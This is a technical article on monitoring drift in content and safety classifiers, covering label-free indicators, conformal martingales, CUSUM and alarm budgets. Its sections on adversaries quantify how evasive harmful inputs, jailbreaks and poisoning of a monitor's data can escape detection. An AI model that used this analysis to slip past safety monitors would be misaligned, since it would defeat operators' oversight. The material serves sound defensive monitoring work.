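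Their system, DriftGuard, compares each new batch with a reference batch in up to seven ways. Four comparisons need no labels, and three use human annotations. The table shows the changes they measured, averaged over three training runs.

| Quantity compared | Needs human annotations | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between character patterns in the text | No | 0.078 | 0.280 |
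| Mean entropy | No | +0.007 | +0.219 (alarm) |
| Mean predicted probability of toxicity | No | −0.001 | +0.141 (alarm) |
| Share of comments predicted toxic | No | −0.001 | +0.165 (alarm) |
| Share of comments that attack an identity group | Yes | +0.033 (alarm) | Not available |
| Mean identity-attack score | Yes | +0.031 (alarm) | Not available |
| Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | Yes | +0.012 (alarm) | +0.131 (alarm) |

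On Civil Comments, the four label-free monitors raised no alarm when attacks on identity groups increased by about three percentage points. Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring overall text drift is not enough. That is fair, but all three monitors that did raise an alarm used human annotations, so the experiment does not show that a better choice of label-free monitors would have detected the change.

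The alarm levels do not explain why the indicators raised no alarm either. The levels were stricter for the annotated quantities, where a rise of 0.005 in the share of identity attacks was enough for an alarm, while mean entropy had to rise by 0.03. But the share of comments predicted toxic changed by only 0.1 percentage points, and chance alone moves that share by about 0.6 points in a sample of 6,500 comments. Lower alarm levels would have caused false alarms without making the change in abuse any clearer.

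The monitors missed a real change in the kind of abuse, but the classifier's performance also changed little. Its recall in 2017 was 84.5%, just below the 85% target. The published figures imply that about half of the 2017 comments were toxic. If the same was true of the reference comments, recall on them was about 87%, so it fell by two or three points.

On DynaHate, recall was much worse, at 71%, and all three label-free monitors based on the classifier's outputs raised an alarm. Text drift stayed just below its alarm level of 0.30. The rise in flagged posts could still have misled an operator, because the classifier was also missing more hate speech. Its overall accuracy and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 63% of harmless posts, which is probably why the flag rate rose.

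Toxic comments made up about half of each collection, a much larger share than in the traffic of a filter for rare harms. A change among them therefore affected the averages about fifty times as much as it would in the example filter.

### When the correct answer changes but the post does not

Suppose a platform extends its harassment policy to 500 posts a day that it used to allow, and the filter still scores them as harmless. It blocks about 5 of them. Under the new policy, 1,500 posts a day are harmful and the filter catches 905, so recall is 60% and misses rise from 100 to 595. The posts and their scores haven't changed, so none of the label-free indicators change either.

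Better indicators cannot fix this. Any label-free monitor calculates a statistic from the inputs and raises an alarm if the result is extreme enough. If the inputs have the same distribution as before, so does the statistic, and the chance of an alarm is exactly the false-alarm rate. Adding embeddings, scores, confidences or the outputs of a second classifier does not help, because all of them are calculated from the same inputs.

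*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) states the limit using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by no more than the distance between the distributions of windows before and after the change. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a distance of 0.03, the monitor can detect the change at most 8% of the time. The distance is zero only if the whole window, not just each item in it, has the same distribution before and after the change. For example, if the same posts began to arrive in bursts, a monitor that compared neighbouring posts might detect the change.

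Sanderink also tested the limit on CIFAR-10 images, using a model that predicts how likely each classification is to be wrong. Averaged over 10,000 images, its predictions distinguished corrupted images from clean ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.955. When only the labels changed and the images stayed the same, the ROC-AUC was exactly 0.500, which is chance. In stock-market data, such averages identified days when a trading model failed with a ROC-AUC of about 0.55, barely better than chance. A monitor that also used early returns, available before the full outcome was known, reached 0.80.

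The result of exactly 0.500 was certain in advance because identical images get identical predictions. The result of Solozobov's loan experiment was also certain, since only the repayment outcomes changed. Such experiments can reveal a programming error that leaks labels into the monitor, but they add no evidence for the limit, which follows from logic alone.

Hinder and colleagues characterise a change in P(y|x) as a dependence between label and time that remains once the input is known. Testing for that dependence requires labels from more than one period, so old labels alone are not enough, however many the operator has stored.

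### What a benchmark of label-free detectors can establish

Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) state in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* that detectors with access only to features cannot detect a change in P(y|x) unless the inputs also shift. They present this limit as a consequence of the definitions. Solozobov cites the paper as confirming the limit by experiment, but the paper's experiments did not test it.

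The experiments compared seven detectors on eleven real data streams and show how hard such detectors are to evaluate. Only one stream, of sensor readings from insects, had known drift times that allowed a direct evaluation. It contained five abrupt changes. D3, which uses a domain classifier, had the best overall score. It had the longest gaps between false alarms, about 20,700 items on average, and when it detected a change, it did so after about 92 items. But it missed 60% of the changes. BNDM missed none, but its false alarms came about four times as often, and its overall score was a third of D3's.

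For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues retrained a classifier after each alarm and measured its accuracy. This rewards detectors for raising alarms often, whether or not anything has changed. On a stream of outdoor objects, predicting that each item has the same class as the previous one is right about 90% of the time. A detector that keeps restarting the classifier can therefore do well there, because the classifier learns only the most recent class. They also tried dividing the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms, but this favoured detectors that rarely raised one.

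A good result in such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector finds harmful changes. The detector may have scored well only because its alarm frequency suits the measure.

### Conformal blindness

Solozobov also cites a result called conformal blindness as a formal account of undetectable changes in P(y|x), but the result concerns almost the opposite case. The inputs change enormously, the relationship between input and label stays the same, and a monitor that has the labels raises no alarm.

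The monitor is a conformal test martingale, which turns a stream of labelled examples into a running bet:

1. Give each new example a conformity score, which measures how typical its label is for its input.
2. Calculate a p-value, the share of examples so far whose conformity scores are no higher. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Start with a stake of 1 and bet repeatedly that the p-values are not evenly spread. Without a change, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, so a large stake is strong evidence of change.

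In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated pairs of numbers x and y, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The conformity score was the true probability density of y given x. After 10,000 pairs, the means moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and the stake grew beyond 10²⁵⁵. In another simulation, the means moved much further, to (20, 10), and the stake did not grow.

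The method misses the larger move because of its direction. With a correlation of 0.5, a rise of 20 in x should bring a rise of 10 in y, so every y is as typical for its x as before. The conformity scores keep their distribution, and the p-values stay evenly spread. Predictions of y from x also remain valid, with intervals as narrow as before. An operator who cares only about damage to predictions would want no alarm here, and Hallberg Szabadváry acknowledges that the method detects only changes that disrupt its predictions.

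However, such a monitor can miss harmful shifts. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) ran 50 simulations of conformal martingales under label shift. When the shift came early in deployment, only a small fraction of the martingales detected a change that reduced accuracy by more than 10%. When the shift was present from the start, the martingales did not grow because there were no earlier examples for comparison.

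A follow-up paper, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), is more worrying for anyone who monitors confidence. Hallberg Szabadváry trained a classifier on handwritten digits and used its confidence in its top answer as the conformity score, which requires no labels. Hallberg Szabadváry then replaced each digit in the test stream with a handwritten letter, chosen at random from the five that gave the closest confidence to that digit's. Every answer the classifier gave on the new stream was wrong because it contained only letters, yet the martingale behaved just as it had on digits.

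A KS test, PSI or any other comparison of confidence alone would also miss this change, since the distribution of confidence stays almost the same. Natural traffic is unlikely to match this closely. The martingale quickly detected ordinary letters in the stream when they were not matched.

Hallberg Szabadváry also shows how to divide the difference between old and new data into a part that changes the distribution of conformity scores and a part that the scores hide. Let P be the old distribution, T the new one, and Q the distribution closest to T that keeps the old distribution of scores. Then

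KL(P‖T) = KL(Q‖T) + KL(P‖Q)

where the first term on the right is the detectable part and the second is the hidden part. In the experiment, T is the ordinary letters and Q the matched ones. The hidden part disappears if the score is the ratio between the new and old probability densities, but calculating that ratio requires knowing the new distribution. A domain classifier estimates it from the window, which is one reason to run such a classifier on embeddings as well as monitoring confidence. It could easily tell letters from digits. It could not detect the extended harassment policy, because there the old and new posts have the same distribution.

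### Whether real changes also move the inputs

Defenders of label-free monitoring can reply that pure changes in P(y|x) are mostly a theoretical problem, because new abuse usually brings new words, targets and topics. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that a change in what each class looks like often also changes the inputs as a whole. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* likewise counts mixed drift, in which the inputs and the correct labels change together, as detectable without labels. The DynaHate alarms also support the reply, since the classifier's outputs changed a great deal when its recall was poor.

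The reply holds better for some kinds of data than for others. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision, because people label different images consistently. In tables of records, changes in P(y|x) are common, because the tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. For example, a lender's applicants might report the same incomes and debts as last year while a factory closure makes many of them more likely to default. If the lender's table does not include applicants' employers, the closure changes only P(y|x). If the table included local unemployment, the closure would show up as a change in the inputs.

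The same applies to a content filter that reads each post in isolation. "See you after school" may be friendly or threatening depending on the conversation. If such posts start to appear in hostile threads, their text stays the same, but a monitor that also receives the earlier messages could detect the change. Recording more context can therefore help an operator detect some changes, but not changes in the rules themselves. The platform does know when it has rewritten its own policy, though, and can relabel stored posts under the new rules.

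Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, point out that label-free detectors rely on changes in the correct answers coming with changes in the inputs, which isn't guaranteed. Their own detector, CDSeer, uses a few labels. It groups recent items into clusters, has experts label a small sample from them, and spreads those labels to similar items to train a second model. It raises an alarm when this model and the deployed one disagree more often than before. On data from the telecommunications company Ericsson, CDSeer was 57.1% more precise than an earlier method that also used some labels, and it used 99% fewer labels.

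Even when the inputs change, the change may be too small for the indicators to detect, as it was when harmful posts became milder. The reply is therefore least reassuring for filters against rare and serious harms.

Narrow indicators, such as daily counts of individual words and emojis, can detect smaller changes. Suppose an emoji appears in 100 posts a day, some users adopt it as a slur, and it starts to appear in 200. That changes 0.1% of the example filter's traffic, far too little for PSI or a domain classifier to detect. But the increase is nearly six times its chance variation, so it would be statistically significant even if the operator tracked 10,000 words and emojis separately and applied a Bonferroni correction. However, the count would rise in the same way if the emoji became popular for a harmless reason, so someone has to read the posts to learn whether its meaning has changed.

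## Attackers who keep their inputs looking normal

In the examples so far, harmful inputs changed for reasons unrelated to the filter. An attacker, by contrast, changes an input because the filter would block it, and keeps the changes that get past it. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three distinguishing traits of this kind of drift: only the harmful inputs change, the direction of the change depends on the classifier in use, and the sole purpose of the change is to make that classifier fail.

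Attackers who keep their inputs looking normal are a particular problem for score monitoring. An input gets past the example filter only if it scores below 2.33, and 98% of traffic scores below that. Failed attempts may raise the flag rate for a while, but as attackers learn what works, their scores move into the range of ordinary traffic and the flag rate falls back.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* slightly overstates the problem when it says that label-free monitors cannot detect fraudsters who keep the statistical profile of honest transactions. If fraudsters whom a bank used to catch start to imitate honest customers, their suspicious transactions disappear, and the overall mix of transactions changes. But the change can be no larger than the fraudsters' share of the traffic, which is usually tiny.

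### Fifty items a day

Suppose attackers use evasion to get 50 more harmful posts a day past the example filter, which already misses 100. Daily misses rise by half, but 50 posts among 100,000 can shift the cumulative distribution of scores, or of any other feature, by at most 0.0005.

With n items in each window, a KS test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). Detecting a gap of 0.0005 therefore takes about 15 million items in each window, or about 150 days of traffic. By the time the recent window is full, 7,500 extra harmful posts have got through. Ordinary changes in slang and news would also have moved the scores by far more than 0.0005 over those months.

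Even this is the best case for the monitor, where the filter used to catch those 50 posts. If they instead come from new attackers and score like the harmless posts that pass, they barely change the distribution.

| | Posts the filter used to catch | Posts from new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the score distribution | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Traffic a KS test needs in each window | 150 days | More than 1,000 years |
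| Posts blocked per day (normally 1,890) | 1,840 | About 1,890 |
| Recall (normally 90%) | 85% | 86% |

A test on the flag rate does much better in the first case, where it needs only about six days of traffic in each window. But the operator might mistake the drop in blocked posts for good news, as when harmful posts became milder. In the second case, the flag rate does not change.

Watching the region just below the threshold does not help much either. Suppose the new attackers stop adjusting their posts as soon as they succeed, so that all 50 posts score within 0.5 of the threshold. About 2,400 posts a day normally fall in that band, and an increase of 50 is about one standard deviation of the daily count.

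A small window may also miss all 50 posts, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of doing so. In Sandoval and Topcu's simulations, harm campaigns typically had to exceed a tenth of all traffic before a monitor raised an alarm, which is more than 200 times the share that these 50 posts make up.

### Leong's test with 22 inputs

Leong took 22 harmful inputs that had got past DeBERTa, one of the small safety classifiers in the main benchmark, and streamed them through all four classifiers in 40 runs each. DeBERTa's score monitor raised no valid alarm in 38 of its 40 runs. DeBERTa gave most of the inputs a score of about 0.01, similar to the scores of the harmless prompts in the reference sample.

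Llama Guard, which nobody had targeted, gave the same inputs an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for the reference prompts. Its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs, each time because scores had moved towards "unsafe".

All the runs reused the same 22 inputs, so they are far from independent, and these figures do not estimate how often evasion goes unnoticed. With windows of 200 scores, no classifier's monitor detected the inputs reliably. The software also shortened 4 of the 22 texts, and DeBERTa scored the shortened versions as harmful, at 0.75 or more. Those four could have created a gap of about 0.18 in DeBERTa's scores, but the alarm level in one of Leong's other experiments with DeBERTa was 0.292. The monitor therefore raised no alarm despite the four high scores.

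### A classifier that attackers cannot see

When an attacker alters an input to get past one classifier, a second classifier often still flags it as harmful. An operator can therefore watch for inputs on which the two disagree, but an attacker who knows about both can search for inputs that pass both.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested this idea with a hidden classifier. They divided the features between two models, used one to make the decisions and kept the other's output secret. Attackers can probe the visible model as often as they like without learning how the hidden one uses its features. When the two models start to disagree more often, the system requests labels to check the suspected drift.

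They compared the hidden classifier with their earlier margin-density monitor, which depends on some features staying the same. An attacker has reason to change all of them, and their simulated attacker also discarded any input that seemed likely to land near the boundary. On four data sets, including phishing pages and mouse movements that distinguish people from bots, the hidden classifier detected the attack every time, while margin density never did. Accuracy over the whole stream was 69–74% without detection and 85–97% with the hidden classifier and retraining, which used labels for at most 5% of items.

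The simulated attack was much easier to notice than one involving 50 posts in 100,000, because half of each stream was malicious and every malicious item changed when the attack began. The simulated attacker also did not know that a hidden model existed. The visible model could not use the features reserved for the hidden one, which could somewhat reduce its accuracy in normal operation.

For rare attacks, disagreement between classifiers is probably more useful for choosing which posts to review than for raising alarms. Suppose a second classifier flags all 50 evading posts and 0.5% of the harmless posts that the example filter passes, which is 490 a day. The attack raises the daily count of disagreements from 490 to 540, only a little more than two standard deviations. But about one in eleven of those 540 posts is harmful, compared with about one in 650 among all passed posts.

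### Slow change and a moving reference

A fixed reference sample gradually stops resembling ordinary traffic, so an operator may replace it with a rolling one, such as the previous week's posts. Leong recommends this for long deployments in which harmless traffic drifts. But a rolling reference also absorbs harmful change if that change happens slowly enough.

Suppose the example filter starts missing posts it used to catch, one more each day than the day before. After a year it misses 465 harmful posts a day instead of 100, and recall has fallen to 53.5%. If a monitor compares each week with the week before, the two weeks differ by at most 7 posts a day. That is a gap of 0.00007 in the score distribution, far below the critical value of 0.0023 for windows of one week's traffic. The number of blocked posts falls by about 50 a week, too few for a test on the flag rate, which can only detect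 a fall of about 316 or more.

With a fixed reference week from before the attack, the difference accumulates. A test on the flag rate reaches its critical value after about seven weeks, when recall is still 85%. The KS test takes nearly eight months, by which time recall is about 67%. Harmless drift accumulates too, so the alarm may go off much earlier for reasons unrelated to the attack. An operator can keep both kinds of reference and use the fixed one to check how far traffic has moved since someone last measured recall.

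Gradual change delayed detection in Leong's experiments even with a frozen reference of 100 scores. When paraphrased harmful prompts replaced harmless ones over a span of 50 prompts, the KS monitor took 94 prompts on average to raise an alarm. When the change took 200 prompts, the delay was 210 prompts, and the monitor missed the change in one stream in ten.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better suited to small persistent changes. It adds up how far each score exceeds its usual level, minus a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total gets large. In Leong's simulations, CUSUM detected unusual scores that made up 4% of traffic after about 930 items, while the KS monitor detected them only when they made up 20%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on varied harmless traffic is less clear. In one run it raised false alarms almost all the time, and in another run of nominally the same experiment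 the rate was about 7%. CUSUM also can't detect inputs whose scores look normal, since they add nothing unusual to the total.

### Blind spots that come from the windows

The choice of windows also creates blind spots. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) worked out which changes escape a detector that compares two windows, even when it has unlimited data and a perfect measure of distance. Such a detector compares the average distributions in the two windows, so it misses a change only if those averages are equal for every pair of windows it compares.

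When a monitor compares the averages of two adjacent one-week sliding windows, the only changes it can never detect are those that repeat every week. If abuse surges every Saturday, any seven days contain one surge, so the two averages are always the same. A slow, steady rise does change the averages, but the rolling monitor in the example above misses it because one week has too few posts to reveal so small a difference. Longer windows would help.

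Hinder and colleagues used MMD to confirm the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 items. A detector that compared two sliding windows missed a repeating pattern, with the lowest p-value in each stream usually between 0.27 and 0.39, but a detector with a growing reference sample found it easily. Fewer changes will go undetected if detectors with different windows are combined, because a change then has to get past all of them.

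They also used this effect to detect a leak in water pipes. Water consumption follows a weekly cycle, which can hide a leak or look like one. With one-day windows, a monitor of pipe pressure flagged weekends. With one-week windows, it mostly ignored the cycle and detected the leak. An operator of a content filter can choose windows in the same way to ignore weekly cycles, but the monitor will then miss an attack that follows the same cycle.

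### Attacks on the monitor's own data

An attacker can also influence the data a monitor or classifier learns from, which is called poisoning. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) argues that standard drift detectors have no protection against this, because their statistics respond to any disturbance in the data. Its taxonomy covers attacks that slow, exaggerate, misdirect or cancel the response to a real change.

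A rolling reference is inherently vulnerable to these attacks because everyone who sends inputs helps define what is normal. Automatic retraining is even riskier. If a false alarm makes a system retrain on recent traffic, anyone who can cause the alarm can also influence what the new classifier learns.

### How a jailbreak detector aged in nine months

Most of the evidence above comes from simulated attackers. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) instead used 3,900 jailbreaks that people had written and shared in 2023, along with 19,650 harmless prompts from real users, spread over ten months. They drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked, choosing templates more often when they were popular or gaining votes. The dates of these jailbreaks therefore reflect when a template was popular, not when somebody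 used it in an attack.

A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. If the example filter's miss rate rose by the same 5.3 percentage points, it would miss 53 more harmful posts a day. A KS test would need 150 days of traffic to detect a change of almost exactly this size.

Retraining prevented nearly all the loss. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while a detector retrained every week caught 99.7%. The result was the same whether the new labels came from people or from the detector's own predictions. Piet and colleagues attribute this to slow drift, with new jailbreaks resembling old ones closely enough for the previous week's detector to label them correctly.

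Retraining the detector on its own predictions helped less when it started with less data. With one week of human labels and monthly retraining, it caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 95.5% without retraining. The method is also weak against new kinds of attack, because the detector labels a missed jailbreak as harmless and then trains on that label. For two types of automatically generated attack absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that drew a harmful answer.

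A separate check caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks by testing what the prompts did. It took prompts that had produced a harmful answer, swapped in other harmful requests, and tested whether a language model answered those too. This takes far more computation than calculating a score, but the result does not depend on whether the wording looks familiar.

Piet and colleagues assume attackers do not know about the detector. The people who wrote these jailbreaks were trying to get past chatbots' safety training, and the detector's performance declined as a side effect. It would probably decline faster if attackers could test their prompts against the detector.

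### Attacks that monitors do detect

Many attackers are less careful, and their inputs shift scores and embeddings. In the image experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, KS tests on the classifier's outputs detected adversarial images in 43% of comparisons with 100 images and 90% with 10,000. The adversarial images came from a standard method designed only to fool the classifier, not to evade a monitor, and they made up at least a tenth of the sample. When a change affects only a small share of the data, Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers instead, though their warning about worst-case attacks still applies.

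Fooling a classifier and a drift monitor together can be harder than fooling the classifier alone. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied systems that send the most unusual programs to human analysts. Larger changes to a malicious program generally made the classifier more likely to accept it. But beyond a certain point, they also made the program look less like any known one, so a drift detector that measures distance from typical examples became more likely to flag it. A detector based on distance from the decision boundary offered less protection, because a very unusual program can lie far from the boundary on the harmless side. Attacks on the classifier and the detector together could still succeed.

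Attacks are also easier to find when people copy them. The votes on the jailbreak website show that people converge on a few templates that work, and fifty posts that share a template are easier to find than fifty unrelated ones. A daily count of individual phrases can reveal such a template even when the score distribution has hardly moved, just as it could reveal the emoji that became a slur.

Spam and most fraud are profitable only at scale, so it is hard for those attackers to avoid sending many inputs and reusing content. Someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions from a chatbot has much less need to do either, because they have to get past its filter only once.

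## Running the monitor and answering its alarms

No monitor will reliably catch someone who needs to get past a filter only once. Many other changes build up over days or weeks, and an operator can detect some of them in time to act. Doing so depends heavily on choices the operator makes before the first alarm: which data count as normal, how often to test, and how many false alarms the staff can handle.

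### Choosing the reference sample

An operator can take the reference sample from the classifier's training data, from labelled validation data or from live traffic. Training data are a poor choice for tests on scores or embeddings, because these often differ slightly between items a neural network has trained on and new ones. Validation data avoid that problem, but developers often fill them with harmful and difficult items, so ordinary traffic may appear to have drifted as soon as monitoring starts. Live traffic is usually best if reviewers measured recall in the same period. The sample should include both blocked and passed posts, because the windows will too.

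The operator must also decide whether to freeze the reference or let it roll forward. Pullu and colleagues used both and found that a frozen reference needs much less computation. But a frozen standard can become outdated, as *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) found with anomaly detectors for industrial control systems. For four detectors that the paper had diagnosed as needing an update, an alarm level based on normal training data later flagged about 80% of normal moments. Keeping the reference frozen but resetting the alarm level to the 99th percentile of recent values reduced this to between 2% and 10%.

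Updating the reference on a rolling basis had mixed results. The study refitted it every hour on 12 hours of data, leaving out the latest hour, which keeps a new fault from entering the reference immediately. One detector's ROC-AUC was 0.848 with the frozen reference and 0.709 with the rolling one, but 0.920 when the updates had a safeguard. A rolling reference or a rolling alarm level can adapt to slow harmful change and miss it, so both need a frozen sample alongside them.

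### Windows and segments

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows may miss rapid drift and small ones may miss gradual drift. The table shows this trade-off for the example filter's count of blocked posts when the alarm level is three standard deviations below normal. Its figures hold if only recall changes and the reference is long enough that its own chance variation doesn't matter.

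| Window | Posts normally blocked | Standard deviation | Fall in recall that brings the count to the alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 79 | 9 | 63 points |
| One day | 1,890 | 43 | 13 points |
| One week | 13,230 | 114 | 5 points |

An operator can run hourly windows to catch breakdowns and weekly ones to catch slower changes. Hourly and daily windows need to be compared with matching past periods, for example a Tuesday afternoon with earlier Tuesday afternoons. Observed counts vary more than they would by chance alone, so the operator should estimate the standard deviation from ordinary past weeks.

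Splitting traffic by language, product or customer reveals changes that are hard to see in the total. Suppose 2% of posts are in Portuguese, and recall for those posts falls from 90% to 30%. The filter then blocks 84 fewer posts a week. This drop is less than one standard deviation of the weekly total, but about five standard deviations of the Portuguese count. Splitting also prevents a false alarm when a large new customer changes the overall mix but the existing segments stay the same.

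### Recording what runs upstream

The log should record each score with the versions of the classifier, embedding model, threshold, written policy and any software that cleans or shortens the text. If the classifier uses data from other systems, the log should also record whether each look-up succeeded and how old the data were. Without these records, an engineer who gets an alarm cannot easily tell whether the users or the software changed.

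The log should also distinguish real scores from defaults recorded when the model gives no score. Leong found that language models that reason before giving a safety score can use up their allowance of tokens (word fragments) before answering. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models gave no valid score for any of 100 prompts. Software that reads an empty reply as a default score would hide this failure. For OpenAI's o3, half the harmless prompts got a valid score at about 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with adversarial endings needed about 117. A limit between those two figures would lose scores mainly for the harmful prompts.

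As a safeguard, the operator can store about a thousand raw posts and score them again every day, which takes little compute. Because the posts stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the operator's own system.

### Setting an alarm budget

A daily test at the 5% level produces about 18 false alarms a year. Testing ten indicators in each of twenty segments means 200 tests and about ten false alarms every day. Staff will soon stop investigating them. In their 2024 paper on expert monitoring, Leest and colleagues cite an on-call engineer who said the main difficulties included alert fatigue and knowing the business well enough to judge which alerts need action.

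It is better to set the test level from the number of false alarms that staff can investigate. If they can handle one a month across all 200 daily tests, each test must run at a level of about 0.016%. For a KS test, this raises the critical value by 60%, so detecting the same gap takes about two and a half times as many items. Each extra indicator or segment makes the others less sensitive, so the operator should include only those whose alarms would lead to action.

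False alarms also tend to come in runs when every test uses the same reference sample. If that sample contains unusually few long posts, every later day will seem to contain too many.

A drift test's stated significance level can poorly predict how many alarms it will raise. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features and no drift. With daily batches of 200, KS tests raised an alarm on an average of 0.2 of the 30 days. Even a single test at the 5% level should have raised one on 1.5 days, so the monitor was probably stricter than its stated level. With batches of 50, PSI with a fixed threshold raised an alarm every day. Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the paper's appendix gives identical counts with and without it. An operator should therefore count false alarms on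 the system's own drift-free traffic.

### Alarm levels from clean traffic

To limit false alarms, the operator can set alarm levels as Leong did, from the highest value that each indicator reaches in each stretch of drift-free traffic. This automatically accounts for overlapping windows and repeated tests. Each stretch should be as long as the period over which the operator wants to limit false alarms. If there are too few drift-free stretches, the operator can build artificial ones by drawing whole days at random from past traffic, which preserves the daily cycle.

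The method needs many stretches. Leong used only 50 per classifier, so the true false-alarm rate could be from about 1% to 12% per stream. The rates Leong measured, 2.0% to 9.5%, fall in that range, so the differences between classifiers may be due to chance. Sandoval and Topcu replayed 2,000 drift-free items as 4,000 artificial streams, which estimates the rate more precisely. But the replayed streams contain only the kinds of traffic found in the original 2,000 items.

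Leong's test on mixed harmless traffic shows that the false-alarm rate depends on the data used to set the alarm level. The test combined 3,768 prompts from a safety data set, ordinary chatbot requests, code, creative writing and longer conversations. When the alarm level was set on the safety data set alone, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate on DeBERTa's scores rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the level on a representative sample of the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

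The increase could be larger in real use. Leong removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, but a live monitor would receive those prompts too. Code also made up only about 2% of the final mixture instead of the planned 15%. The remedy should work for other classifiers, but the exact rates may not apply to them because the test covered only one.

### Adding up small changes

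An operator can also apply CUSUM to daily counts. To watch for a fall in blocked posts, let z be the number of standard deviations by which today's count lies below normal. The running total is then

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

where k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a level h. Days near or above the normal count push the total back towards zero, while a run of low days makes it grow.

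For the example filter, suppose k is 0.5 and h is 5. If daily counts vary only by chance, this chart raises a false alarm about once in 940 days. If recall falls from 90% to 85%, the filter blocks 50 fewer posts a day, or about 1.16 standard deviations. The total then grows by an average of 0.66 a day and sets off the alarm after about eight days. Testing each day's count separately, with the same false-alarm rate, would take about 36 days to detect the drop.

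In Leong's simulations, CUSUM could detect unusual scores when they made up 4% of traffic, while a KS test on the latest 100 scores could detect them only at 20%. When they made up 12%, CUSUM detected every change, after 88 items on average, while the KS test detected 55% of the changes, after about 1,420 items.

Several choices in the comparison favoured CUSUM. The unusual scores came from a normal distribution instead of real prompts, and every detector started at the moment of the change. A KS test with longer windows would also have detected smaller shares of unusual scores. Both methods had a target of false alarms in 5% of streams, which would still mean one false alarm a day at the example filter's volume.

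Leong's two runs on real mixed traffic gave conflicting false-alarm rates for CUSUM, 100% and about 7%. The higher rate is plausible because CUSUM's running total keeps growing until the alarm goes off whenever harmless traffic shifts by more than the allowance k and stays there. An operator should run CUSUM on several weeks of past traffic before relying on it.

### Test martingales

Test martingales, which bet against the assumption that nothing has changed, can limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of a monitor. In a simple version, each new p-value changes the stake M by the rule

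M_t = M_(t−1) × (1 + ε(p_t − 0.5))

where the bettor chooses ε before seeing the item. With ε = −1, a bet on small p-values, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. With an alarm level of c times the starting stake, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c, or 1% if c is 100. A daily test at the 1% level would raise three or four a year.

This limit makes detection slower, partly because a stake that has shrunk over a year without drift must recover before it can reach the alarm level. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this delay by adding up the values of hypothetical bets, one started at each past item. Its guarantee is weaker, since it ensures only that false alarms come at least c items apart on average.

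*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two martingales to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. One tracks only the inputs, while the main one tracks how well the model's predictions fit the true labels and so cannot run on unlabelled traffic. When the input martingale detects a change, the system reweights old data to resemble the new inputs, and the main martingale tests whether the reweighted data explain the results. If they do, there is no alarm. An alarm from both martingales suggests that the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to work. An alarm from the main one alone suggests concept shift.

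In 200 simulations with medical-spending data, a standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms after a mild shift that left the predictions reliable, but the reweighted one did not. When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, the main martingale took about 116 items to detect it, compared with 537 for an earlier method that tracks errors directly and has a similar guarantee. A filter's operator could run the main martingale on posts that reviewers label at random, though it would need far more posts to detect a change when only 1% are harmful. The guarantee also requires that new items not depend on the order of earlier ones, a condition that early versions of the paper left out. A burst of copies of one spam message would probably violate this condition.

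Leong's results suggest that a martingale does not detect more than a well-calibrated KS test. A martingale with a single setting for all four safety classifiers raised false alarms in at most 1% of streams. But when simulated unusual scores made up 20% of traffic, it detected only 13% of the changes for Llama Guard, while the KS test detected 97%. A second martingale took an average of 36 prompts to detect a full shift, compared with 28 for the KS test when it had the same reference scores. The martingales' guarantees also require an exactly known reference. In another of Leong's simulations, estimating the reference mean from 500 scores raised the false-alarm rate from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%.

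### Ruling out a data fault

After an alarm, the engineer should check the operator's own system before studying the users. The useful records are the version log, the shares of missing values and invalid scores, and the stored posts that the system rescores every day. If a fault caused the alarm, the engineer should repair it and then rescreen the posts that the filter passed while the fault was present.

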